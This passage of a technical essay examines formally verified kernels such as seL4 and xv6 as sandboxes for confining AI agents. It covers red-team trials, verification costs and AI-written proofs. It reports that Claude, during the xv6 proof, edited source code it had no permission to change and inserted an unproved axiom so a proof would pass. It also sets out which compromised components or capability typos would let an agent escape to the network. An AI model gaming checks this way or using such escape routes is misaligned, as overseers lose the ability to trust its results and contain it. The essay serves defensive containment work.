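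On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacking conference DEF CON and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced a week later that they had failed. Neither his announcement nor DARPA's *HACMS* gives the attendees' level of access or how long they had, so the challenge adds little to the evidence from the earlier trials.

### How much a failed attack proves

The trials are good evidence that the redesign worked as a whole. The Red Team took over the original helicopter in under an hour but could not take over the rebuilt one in six weeks. It is harder to say how much of this was due to seL4, because the quadcopter had already withstood remote attacks in the first phase, when it ran a different operating system. By then its developers had rewritten most of the software in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, and had made the aircraft reject unauthenticated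 commands. Only the attacks from inside the Linux partition directly tested seL4's isolation.

DARPA writes that nobody has hacked the system "to this day". Draper Laboratory credits the defenders with an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained when the programme ended. It also mentions that the Red Team had found a replay attack by hand, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. Ivory does not prevent this attack because replaying a message does not violate memory safety.

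These accounts are probably compatible. Draper's report covers every vehicle in the programme, including ground vehicles, while the Red Team reported finding no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components. The Red Team also found many vulnerabilities in the intermediate versions, which the developers then fixed. A trial can reveal vulnerabilities that a kernel proof can't, because it tests the unverified parts and the connections between them.

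DARPA goes too far, however, when it says that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The kernel they faced may well have had no exploitable bugs, but no theorem guaranteed that. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor, and the proofs for that configuration still cover functional correctness but not integrity. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and Boeing first put seL4 underneath the existing Linux system, which suggests that it kept the processor. No seL4 proof has ever covered virtual machines on x86.

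The trials also put only a loose limit on what a human team could do. Suppose a team of this strength has a chance p of succeeding in each assessment, and treat the three assessments after the rebuilding began as independent. The chance of three failures in a row is

(1 − p)³,

which is still 5% when p is 63%. The Red Team's close knowledge of the design makes the result more persuasive than this count suggests, but its failure doesn't limit what a stronger attacker could do. In OpenAI's search of Linux, three months and a newer model were enough to multiply the number of working exploits by more than five. A trial against a 2026 model would be far more informative than one against people in 2017.

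The Red Team also had a different goal from an escaping agent's. It had to interfere with the flight, and the defenders did not need to keep it off the network. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a quadcopter design in which the camera's virtual machine controlled the WiFi link, so an agent in that virtual machine could have contacted the outside world from the start.

### Which components can fall

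Above the kernel, a useful sandbox needs a VMM for the agent's virtual machine, a network driver, a network stack that turns data into packets, and a filter that decides which packets may leave. If several programs share the network card, the system also needs what Heiser's group calls a virtualiser, which gives each program only its own packets. An initialiser creates the components when the machine starts and distributes their capabilities.

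The table assumes that the kernel is correct and the agent's traffic passes through the filter before it reaches the driver.

| Component under attacker's control | What the attacker gains | Does isolation survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Guest operating system | Everything inside the virtual machine | Yes |
| VMM | Control of the one virtual machine it serves | Yes |
| Network stack used only by the agent | Power to change or invent the agent's packets | Yes, because the filter still checks them |
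| Network driver | Unfiltered use of the network | Other components' memory stays protected if an IOMMU restricts the card's DMA, but the agent is on the network |
| Virtualiser | Access to the traffic of every program that shares the card | Not between those programs |
| Filter | Any connection the driver can make | Memory stays protected, but the agent is on the network |
| Initialiser | Any capability in the system | No |

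Heiser leaves the virtual machine monitor (VMM) out of the trusted computing base for isolation because the kernel restricts each VMM like any other program. The x86 escape that the seL4 Foundation fixed in 2026 was an exception, and it occurred in a build without a proof.

On the helicopter, an attacker who took over even the network component could do little harm. They could change or insert packets but could not forge a command, because a separate component checked that each command was authentic. Encryption doesn't protect a sandbox in the same way, because an agent that takes over the network driver can send its own messages without forging anyone else's. The operator therefore has to trust the driver and the filter, or put a second filter on another machine.

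### A mistake the kernel enforces

The initial distribution of capabilities matters as much as the code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* estimates that a system the size of the quadcopter's mission computer contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and warns that a configuration error could break the system's security.

A much smaller example system has three components and two pages of shared memory. The agent should put its packets in page 1, the filter should copy the permitted ones to page 2, and the driver should send whatever is in page 2.

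| Component | Intended access | Access after a typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Write page 1 | Write page 2 |
| Filter | Read page 1, write page 2 | Read page 1, write page 2 |
| Driver | Read page 2 | Read page 2 |

Because somebody typed a 2 instead of a 1, the agent can write its packets where the driver collects them, bypassing the filter. The agent has a valid capability for page 2, so the kernel sets up its access exactly as the configuration requires. Checking that the agent can reach a permitted website might not reveal the mistake, because its packets still arrive. The operator has to check that the agent can't reach a forbidden one.

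The integrity theorem applies only if the system's starting state s₀ conforms to the policy. Let p be the policy the operator intended, and p′ the policy that matches the capabilities in the last column. Since s₀ does not conform to p, the theorem guarantees nothing about p. But s₀ may well conform to p′, and then the theorem guarantees that the kernel will enforce p′, including the agent's access to page 2.

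### Proofs about the starting state

Developers describe the components and the connections between them instead of writing out tens of thousands of capabilities by hand. A tool expands this description into a full list in a language called capDL, and the initialiser then creates the objects and capabilities on the list. A mistake at either step could give the agent access that isn't in the description.

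The CAmkES framework, which the HACMS teams used, produces a proof about the first step for each system. It groups the capabilities on the list by component, works out which components have authority over which others, and proves that the result matches the description. The proof would fail if the tool had added the agent's access to page 2 by mistake, but it would succeed if a person had written that access into the description, because both versions would then contain it. The second step depends on the initialiser, where the proof covered the design but not the code.

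The newer framework Microkit is simpler. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (2024), Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues verify its translation from system descriptions to capDL. They also prove that its library, about 300 lines of C that connect each component to the kernel, meets its specification. Automatic solvers do the proofs, so developers can rerun them after a change without writing new ones by hand. Weibel and colleagues list gaps that still prevent an end-to-end proof. Their work also supports only kernels without the MCS features and only 32-bit processors, while the strongest proofs for virtual machines are for 64-bit Arm.

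A system's description can be wrong even if it is translated correctly. Lesley Rossouw of UNSW says in an abstract published by the seL4 Foundation that Microkit systems become very difficult to put together when the code base is large. Rossouw's tool, Acacia, generates the description from a shorter one, which gives people fewer chances to make mistakes but adds another program that has to work correctly.

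Microkit's fixed set of components suits a drone or a network filter, but Weibel and colleagues say it is incompatible with cloud hosting, where virtual machines are created and removed while the system runs. A service that creates a new sandbox for every agent has the same problem. The operator could prepare a fixed number of virtual machines and reuse them, but would need a reliable way to clear each one between agents. Guangtao Zhu is building a more flexible alternative called Carrels, which creates and destroys isolated containers on seL4 while the system runs. A proof about the starting state would not be enough for such a system, because the component that creates the containers keeps granting capabilities after startup.

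### Small components and the gap below them

LionsOS, the operating system from Heiser's group, consists of many small programs that seL4 keeps apart. Most of the components in Heiser's payment terminal, including the virtualisers, have fewer than 500 lines of code. Because the kernel enforces the boundaries between programs, researchers can verify each program separately. Policies are also simple, since developers write each one for a single use and replace the module if the use changes.

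Verification of these programs has only begun. Sison's status chart from July 2026 lists two virtualisers, one for storage devices and one for Ethernet. His group had finished the proof of one, on RISC-V, and was still working on the other. The programs that use these services, including virtual machines, had no proofs. Alain Kägi of Lewis & Clark College reports a verified C implementation of UDP, one of the simpler internet protocols, but the payment terminal uses an existing network stack from another project.

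All such proofs rely on system calls doing what the reference manual says, which Trustworthy Systems is still trying to prove in its project *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap*. Weibel and colleagues therefore had to assume that the kernel behaves as Microkit expects. Galois had a similar problem with its Ethernet driver. The team replaced the system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications, according to Michal Podhradsky, who described the project for the seL4 Foundation.

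Suppose program A waits for a signal from program B. Let P(A) be what must be true of A before the call, R(A) what is true while it waits, and Q(A) what A expects when the call returns. P′(B) and Q′(B) are the corresponding conditions before and after B's signal. Sison and his colleagues want to prove three statements:

- {P(A)} A makes the call and the kernel suspends it {R(A)}
- {R(A)} the kernel handles any event unrelated to the call {R(A)}
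- {R(A) ∧ P′(B)} B sends the signal and the kernel wakes A {Q(A) ∧ Q′(B)}

Together they imply that if P(A) is true when A makes the call, Q(A) is true when the call returns. The second statement has to hold for every unrelated system call and interrupt, however many occur in between. Sison points out that if it were false for a well-formed Microkit system, the kernel would be incorrect, so trying to prove it also checks whether the specification is right. By July 2026 his group had proved, among other things, that receiving a signal leaves most of the state that Microkit relies on unchanged.

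Proofs of individual programs then have to be combined. A filter might correctly reject every forbidden packet it reads, for example, while another program changes a packet in shared memory after the check. *A Rely-Guarantee + Separation Logic for Verifying Microkit-Based Systems* (Junming Zhao, 2026) sets out a method for combining proofs of separate components, including the conditions they place on shared memory, into a proof of a single property of the whole system. For a sandbox, that property could be that no packet from the agent reaches the network card unless the filter has approved it.

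## What verification has cost

Most of the software above the kernel has no proof, partly because proofs take so much skilled work. The best records of that work come from seL4, whose developers have published how many person-years each proof took. A person-year is one person working full-time for a year.

### Eleven person-years or twenty

Published figures for the effort spent on the functional correctness proof differ by almost a factor of two. Heiser (2026) gives 11 person-years, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20. Both figures derive from the same project. The table follows the breakdown that Klein and colleagues published in 2014.

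| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and code of the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Fast path for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Check of the machine code | 2 |
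| capDL model of the kernel and its proof | 2 |

The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years in total. The figure of 20 also includes the specifications and the tools, among them general libraries for reasoning about things like fixed-size machine words. Eleven is the better guide to the effort a second kernel would take, unless the team has to build its own tools first, in which case 20 is better. Klein and colleagues expected experience to cut the proof for a similar new kernel to 6 person-years.

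The work in the table took about 31 person-years. Klein and colleagues' cost figures imply roughly $139,000 per person-year, so the total cost was about $4.3 million. Several entries are rough estimates, but the team counted the effort on integrity and confidentiality week by week.

Those two proofs took less work because they were about the abstract specification. Integrity took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what Klein and colleagues think a direct proof about the code would have needed. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. Half of that went on the theorem itself, 18.5 person-months on removing the choices that the specification had left open and repairing the older proofs afterwards, and 1.8 on the new scheduler. The team estimates that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

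### Lines of proof

People often compare verified systems by their ratio of lines of proof to lines of verified code. Even for seL4 alone, this ratio depends on what people count. The usual figures are 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, about 24 to 1, but the proof total includes libraries and tool-generated proofs. The team wrote 165,000 lines by hand, about 19 to 1. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, so the ratio is now above 80 to 1.

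The next table compares other systems with the 2009 proof. Most of the table's figures come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog. Atmosphere is a Rust microkernel that Chen, Li and colleagues verified with Verus (*Atmosphere*, 2025).

| System | Tool | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
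| seL4, 2009 | Isabelle | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19:1 |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15:1 |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6:1 |
| Atmosphere | Verus | 6,000 | 2,900 for the system calls | 20,100, including all specifications | 3:1 |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Isabelle | Not given | Included in the next column | 330,000, including models | Unknown |

Heiser calls the ratio "meaningless". The sixfold drop in the table is an unreliable measure of whether verification has become easier, partly because the totals count different things. Atmosphere's 20,100 lines include 14,300 lines of specification, while seL4's 165,000 include none. The other 5,800 lines for Atmosphere are proof, about one for each line of code. The Nitro total also includes specifications, which Amazon Science says make up much of it. Nobody outside AWS can calculate a ratio for Nitro, because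 Amazon Science does not give the length of the engine's Rust code.

A line of proof also covers a different amount of reasoning in each tool. In Isabelle or Rocq, a person writes the steps, often by calling a tactic, a small program that carries out part of a proof. One example from He and colleagues is a seL4 theorem that swapping two capabilities leaves no pointer to a missing object. Its proof has three steps because the team had already written suitable tactics and proved the supporting facts. In Verus, an automatic solver does most of the reasoning, which line counts leave out, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck.

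A long proof can be written quickly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that verifying a small teaching kernel took 102 days and 240 lines of proof for every line of the kernel.

Heiser's main objection is that the ratio leaves out what the proof establishes. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers, given the input [3, 1, 3]. If the specification requires only a sorted list of the same length, the function could return [0, 1, 2]. If the specification also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, the function could still return [1, 1, 3]. To guarantee the correct answer, [1, 3, 3], the specification must require a sorted list that contains each number as often as the input does. The same correct sorting code satisfies all three specifications, but each stronger specification needs a longer proof, which makes the ratio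 worse.

Person-years are a fairer measure, though few projects publish them. Chen and colleagues spent about 1.5 person-years verifying Atmosphere, compared with 11 for seL4. Their kernel runs on several cores under a single lock and supports an IOMMU, and Verus checks the whole proof in under 20 seconds on a laptop. Much of the reduction in effort is probably real, but some of it comes from a simpler kernel and some from trusting more software. Atmosphere's proof depends on Verus and its solver, while Isabelle's small core checks every step of seL4's refinement proofs.

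### The square of the specification

A proof about a kernel has to show that every operation preserves every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, there are 100 facts to prove, and a kernel twice the size, with 20 of each, has 400. This suggests that effort should grow roughly with the square of a system's size, and research on seL4 supports this.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues compared the size of formal statements with the length of their proofs in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015). According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, their sample contained 15,018 lemmas, the smaller results that make up a large proof. They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions it depends on. In each of six projects, four of them from seL4, proof length grew with the square of that size.

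The step from proof length to effort comes from Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), who found that the two rise in proportion. Together, the studies suggest

effort ≈ a × S²,

where S is the size of the specification and a depends on the project. For seL4, S was 4,900 lines and the effort 11 person-years. A specification twice as long, at 9,800 lines, would then need 44 person-years, and one ten times as long would need 1,100.

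The rule also helps to explain why Atmosphere took less effort to verify. seL4's abstract specification is about 1.7 times as long as Atmosphere's specification of its system calls, and 1.7² is nearly 3. Size alone would therefore account for a factor of about three in the sevenfold difference if a line of specification means roughly the same in both tools, which is doubtful.

Dividing a system into modules saves effort. If k equal modules are independent, each costs a × (S/k)², and all of them together cost

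k × a × (S/k)² = a × S²/k.

Two independent halves of the 9,800-line specification would therefore take 22 person-years instead of 44. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* points out that real modules save less, because their specifications are longer in total than the original and someone must also prove that the modules work together. Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 would help at all, since almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else. The small, separate programs that run on top of seL4 are much better candidates for modular verification.

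Nobody has tested the combined rule directly. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) warn that the studies measured different things and that nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a whole specification. The quadratic pattern is also much weaker unless researchers ignore definitions that the finished proof never uses, and an engineer can only guess which those are before the proof exists. A later study of about 200 articles in Isabelle's proof archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though software verification work was especially common among those 50. The rule is good enough to show that verification gets expensive as size grows, but it isn't precise enough to quote a customer a price.

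### What this means for Linux

Linux has no complete formal specification, so any estimate has to start from its code. In seL4, longer code comes with a proportionally longer specification. If the same were true of Linux, its 40 million lines would make it about 4,700 times the size of the verified seL4 code, and the quadratic rule would give

11 × 4,700² ≈ 243 million person-years.

If Linux consisted of 4,700 independent modules, each the size of seL4, the total would fall to

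11 × 4,700 ≈ 52,000 person-years.

At seL4's rates that would cost about $7 billion. The largest technology companies could afford it, but they would probably struggle to find enough people who can do the work. The modules are also not independent. A Linux device driver runs with full privilege and can overwrite any other part of the kernel, so a proof about one module is worth little until every other module is proved to stay within its own memory. These calculations go far beyond the data, so the individual figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the two answers shows that a system's structure can matter more to the cost than its length.

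According to Klein and colleagues (2014), the German-led Verisoft-XT project set out to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor functionally correct, but gave that up and demonstrated its methods on a small, idealised hypervisor instead. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 verified systems in use, the largest of which had at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

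Verifying only a small core avoids most of the work but leaves the rest of Linux unverified. KVM and the surrounding Linux kernel have more than two million lines, about 526 times as many as SeKVM's core. If the work grows with the square of the number of lines, verifying all of them would take about 277,000 times as much.

### The cost of change

A proof covers one version of the code, so any change to the code may require changing the proof. The work depends more on how many invariants a change affects than on how many lines it alters. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues gave several examples in 2009, and the first row of this table comes from the 2014 account.

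| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The third change was a large addition that altered 12% of the existing Haskell prototype and added another 37%, but most of the old invariants needed only minor adjustment. Reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but still took a person-year, roughly five times as much effort per line changed as the third change.

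A reply capability lets a program answer a request once. The kernel creates it when the request arrives and deletes it after the answer. Before the kernel had reply capabilities, it created and deleted capabilities only in a few carefully controlled places, and the proofs relied on this. The team now had to show that creating and deleting them was safe in many more places. Some of the conditions for safety were false there, so the team had to write special proofs, or weaken existing invariants and prove the new versions for the whole kernel.

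Verification saves some maintenance too. The proved code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which take up much of the work on an ordinary kernel. In one case the invariants showed that a proposed 20-line optimisation needed only one line.

The work of maintaining the proofs has grown with the number of verified configurations. The proofs had passed 600,000 lines by 2017. In its 2022 roadmap, Proofcraft said that any change to the kernel meant updating the proofs for every configuration it affected. The MCS proofs were on a separate branch, so the engineers could not easily reuse improvements to the main proofs without doing the work twice.

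Major changes to seL4 can take years to verify. Klein, Andronick and colleagues listed MCS's real-time scheduling among the kernel's recent additions in 2017, but the first complete proof of functional correctness for MCS came in June 2026. The delay was partly technical and partly financial. In 2022 Proofcraft had money to start the MCS proof about the C code but not to finish it. For 64-bit Arm, it had funding for the invariants but for neither of the refinement proofs. Both projects eventually received support. The MCS proofs for x86 also had no sponsor in 2022, and they still do not exist.

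Proofs therefore tend to appear for the features that somebody will pay for. Proofcraft credits DARPA with supporting the x86 proof and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with supporting the 64-bit Arm proof. An AI company that wanted to confine agents on x86 servers could sponsor such work itself. The $1.21 million that OpenAI spent on searching Linux would have paid for nearly nine person-years at seL4's rates, though wages have risen since the seL4 work. Even with funding, the proofs would take time, because the engineers need years of experience and many steps must be done in order.

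### The comparison with certification

The seL4 team argues that its proof was cheap by the standards of high-assurance software. The usual benchmark is the Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate product security at levels from EAL1 to EAL7. Klein and colleagues report that designing seL4, writing it and proving its functional correctness cost $362 per line. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level. The seL4 proof also formally links the design to the code, which even EAL7 does not require.

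The seL4 team originally overstated verification's cost advantage over certification. In their 2009 paper, they gave the rule of thumb for EAL6 certification as $10,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million, about 28 times the actual cost of the kernel and its proof. In 2014 the team called the figure an "embarrassing typo". Under the corrected rule, certification would cost less than three times as much as the kernel and its proof.

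Including the later proofs raises the cost to about $500 per line, based on the 31 person-years in the first table. That weakens the comparison further, but it is still half the price of EAL6. However, the EAL6 figure of $1,000 is a round number, and the seL4 team cites no data for it. The two figures also cover different work. Evaluators examine a product's documentation, testing and development process, and search it for vulnerabilities. A customer who needs a certificate would have to pay for that work as well as the proof, although the proof might make some of it easier.

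Verified software clearly takes more work to produce than ordinary software. A kernel of seL4's size would take an estimated 4 person-years to write without any special assurance, according to a standard cost model. seL4 and its correctness proof took 22.7 person-years, more than five times as much. The team expected a repeat to take 8 person-years, twice as much as ordinary software, because the tools and experience would already exist. That would lower the cost to $127 per line.

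The quadratic rule implies that no such price applies to software of every size. In the estimate for a repeat, about 2 of the 8 person-years are for the kernel and 6 for the proof. For a system r times as large, suppose the cost of writing the code grows with r and the cost of the proof with r². Then

cost per line = $127 × (2 + 6r)/8.

This gives $127 when r is 1 and reaches $1,000 when r is about 10, at around 88,000 lines of code. If certification costs the same per line at every size, verification is cheaper than certification for a microkernel but not for an undivided program of several hundred thousand lines.

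## Proofs written with AI agents

Specialists spent most of the person-years behind seL4's proofs working out and writing proof steps. AI agents can now do much of this work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the two verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in 102 days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If both worked on it full-time, that is about 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for seL4's refinement proofs. The figure leaves out the cost of running the agents, and the two projects proved different things. But the xv6 proof covers several parts of the machine that the seL4 proofs assume to be correct.

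### The xv6 theorem

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It is a little shorter than the first verified version of seL4 but more conventional, with a file system and device drivers inside the kernel. Its developers did not design it for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

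The theorem is about the compiled kernel, not the C code. It builds on the formal model of a processor core, written in the Sail language, that RISC-V International, the standard's governing body, has adopted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, serial ports, an interrupt controller, a disk controller that uses DMA, and power failures. They proved that if this machine starts with the exact bytes of the compiled kernel in memory, every possible execution preserves the kernel's invariants. This removes the compiler from the TCB, as translation validation does for seL4.

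Working with the binary means proving that the compiler's tricks are correct. At one point xv6 divides a distance in memory by 360, the size of a record, to find the record's position in a table. Division is slow, so GCC divides by 8 with a shift and then, instead of dividing by 45, multiplies by a constant M for which

45 × M leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2^64.

With 8-bit numbers, M would be 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1. For a record at distance 720, the code would compute 720 / 8 = 90 and then 90 × 165 = 14,850 = 58 × 256 + 2. An 8-bit register keeps only the remainder, 2, which is the right position. The xv6 proof shows that the 64-bit version gives the right position for every record in the table.

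In the model, each instruction consists of smaller steps, such as looking up an address or reading memory. Between any two steps, other cores and devices can act or the power can fail. The steps include the hardware's reads of page tables, so an entry that is only briefly wrong, as in the SeKVM example, can do damage in the model.

There are far too many possible orders of events to examine one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore built MachCSL, a framework based on concurrent separation logic, in which memory has owners and code may use only what it owns. The statement a ↦ v means that address a contains v and that no other code owns a. A lock at address l that protects a counter has the invariant

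(l ↦ 0 ∗ counter ↦ n, for some n) or l ↦ 1.

While l contains 0, the lock is free and owns the counter. To take the lock, a core writes 1 to l and reads the old value in a single step. If the old value was 0, the core now owns the counter. If it was 1, the core tries again. Suppose the counter is at 5 and two cores each add 1. Without a lock, both might read 5 and write 6. The lock prevents the second core from reading the counter until the first has written 6 and returned the counter to the lock, so the result is 7. Each core's proof covers only that core's instructions, and a general theorem combines these proofs into one that holds for every order of events.

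User programs need different treatment because an attacker may have written them. The proof covers every instruction the processor could execute in user mode. After each one, either the processor is still in user mode and the kernel's memory is untouched, or the processor has passed control to the kernel's proper entry point. Since this holds for every instruction, it holds for programs of any length. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had assumed that a core stays awake while it runs a user program, but the proof exposed an instruction that can put it to sleep. This is harmless because a timer interrupt returns control to the kernel.

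xv6 even has a simple sandbox, a command called seccomp that can run an unverified program. The theorem lets such a program print anything on the console, but the program cannot corrupt the kernel or change any file that it did not already have open when it started.

### What the proof covers and lacks

| | xv6 | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code and assembly | Proved | Assumed |
| Management of the TLB | Proved | Assumed |
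| Cores | Eight | One |
| DMA | Proved for the disk driver | Assumed not to touch the wrong memory |
| Compiler | Outside the TCB | Outside the TCB on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V |
| Confidentiality | No | On Arm and RISC-V |
| Every system call finishes | No | Yes |

The DMA row makes xv6 look better for confining an agent than it would be in practice. The xv6 disk driver is part of the kernel, so the proof covers every address the driver gives to the disk controller, and user programs never control a device. On seL4, drivers are user programs, and an agent's virtual machine may contain one. The xv6 proof doesn't address how to confine such a driver.

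The two missing properties matter for a sandbox. The theorem does not rule out one process learning another's secrets. It also does not guarantee progress, because it specifies which outputs are permitted, and producing no output is always permitted. A kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy the theorem, and the theorem would still hold if an agent kept a monitor from ever running. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds, but this does not show that it always will.

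The result also depends on the model of shared memory, which lets cores delay writes and reorder reads. The RISC-V standard permits further kinds of reordering, and the theorem does not apply to a chip that uses them.

xv6 cannot run virtual machines, so nobody would use it to confine an agent. The project matters because it shows that a small team has the resources to formally verify boot code, assembly and concurrent code.

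### Eleven bugs and two shortcuts

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. One involved deleted directories. A Unix program can keep using a directory after another program deletes it, but xv6 did not check whether a directory had been deleted before creating files in it or moving from it to its parent. Claude got stuck trying to prove that a file the kernel was looking up could not already have been freed. The claim was false, and the bug could crash the kernel.

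The verification also exposed a bug in the official Sail model of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean. The first bug matters because the model is part of the TCB.

Another xv6 bug made it impossible for Claude to prove that when xv6 allocates a record for a new file, no other thread can interfere before the allocation is complete. The bug was in the code that releases such records. On one attempt, Claude edited the xv6 source to make the proof work. The researchers noticed because it had no permission to change the official copy. On another attempt, it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The axiom appeared in an automatic report that lists every axiom behind the final theorem. If the researchers had accepted either result, they would have missed the bug.

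The human contribution was large. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed MachCSL, planned the proof in detail, and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Some obstacles required insight into xv6. Its file system saves changes in transactions, each limited to a maximum number of disk blocks. Looking up a long path while other programs delete the directories on it seemed to exceed that limit. The code is safe because another transaction has already recorded the same blocks, so they don't count twice. Once the researchers asked the agent to account for blocks across transactions, it completed the proof. Kaashoek helped create xv6, and both men had worked on verified file systems before, so another team might need longer.

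The agents also made the proofs easier to maintain. A small edit to the C code can shift addresses throughout the binary and break many proofs. Repairing them by hand after every compilation would be impractical, but the agents could do it with little help.

### Tests on other systems code

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures more systematically what agents can prove. It has 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems whose developers had used Verus. Each task is one function with its proof removed, in a file that averages 947 lines, more than half of which are specification. The best combination of model and tools completed over 80% of the tasks and took 7.2 minutes on average. In an earlier experiment on three systems, GPT-4o had completed at most 20%.

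The most convincing results are for Atmosphere, the Rust microkernel. Its code was not yet public, so the models could not have memorised its proofs. The agent completed 83% of the 157 Atmosphere tasks and also proved 33 facts that the kernel's developers had not finished proving. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models probably do better.

People had already written the specifications and divided the proof into lemmas, and the agents received the statement of every existing lemma they might need, so these scores do not measure the ability to verify a kernel from scratch. An 83% score also leaves about 27 tasks unfinished, any of which could hide an exploitable bug.

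In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the approach to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the libraries' compiled code. Zeldovich co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of the xv6 work. The libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed them huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash. There are more than 2^536,870,912 such inputs, and a fuzz test tries a tiny fraction of them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes.

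The proofs come to about 180 million lines, but the property they establish is modest, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers and a fuzz test may exercise only part of a library. The proofs also apply only to RISC-V binaries, while most servers run x86 or Arm binaries, which the compiler generates separately. Work on x86 has begun. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof that AI models produced, with expert guidance, about the behavior of a complete x86 program running on Linux.

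### Linux's eBPF verifier

Trying to prove a program correct can be useful even if nobody completes a proof. eBPF is a feature of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network packets. Because such a program could damage the kernel, a component called the eBPF verifier examines it first and rejects it unless it appears safe. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, calls this component the security boundary for eBPF. The condition it has to meet is called soundness:

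if the verifier accepts program p, then p is safe.

The verifier's name is confusing, because the verifier checks other programs but has no complete proof of its own correctness. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reported using Claude to find logic bugs, which break a program's intended rules without necessarily causing a crash. One method was to ask Claude for an informal proof that the code obeys a rule. Rocq does not check such a proof, but a step that Claude cannot justify may point to a bug.

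Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that this method exposed more than a hundred soundness violations in the eBPF verifier. One had been in the kernel since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. The verifier assumed that a valid pointer is never zero, but applied this rule even when a program compared only the pointer's lower 32 bits. Those bits can all be zero in a valid 64-bit pointer, so the verifier accepted a program with an unsafe memory read. Anthropic reported all the violations to the kernel's developers, who are releasing fixes.

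Anthropic also compared methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in other software. The first results column shows how many the model Mythos 5 found when told which rule the code had broken, and the second shows how many it found without that hint.

| Method | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores many paths through a program at once | 13 | Not given |
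| Fuzzing with checks written by the model | 1 | Not given |

The difference between informal proof and ordinary code review is too small to mean much in a sample of 21. Knowing the rule the code was supposed to follow mattered far more. The model found nearly every violation when it knew the rule, but it was much worse at working out the rule for itself.

Fixing a hundred violations does not make the eBPF verifier sound, since an informal proof can contain mistakes and may overlook cases. A machine-checked proof would guarantee soundness. *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (Khalili and Cauli, May 2026) presents a Huawei project to verify a different eBPF verifier, the one in the DPDK networking toolkit. Fink suggests changing the design instead, so that each eBPF program arrives with a proof of its safety and the kernel only has to check that proof, which is simpler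 than finding it.

### Whether to trust an AI's proof

A proof assistant checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read the 1.6 million lines. They didn't have to trust the thousands of intermediate specifications either, because the agent cannot prove a false one, and if one is too weak, the proof of the final theorem fails. People still have to read the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the model of the machine.

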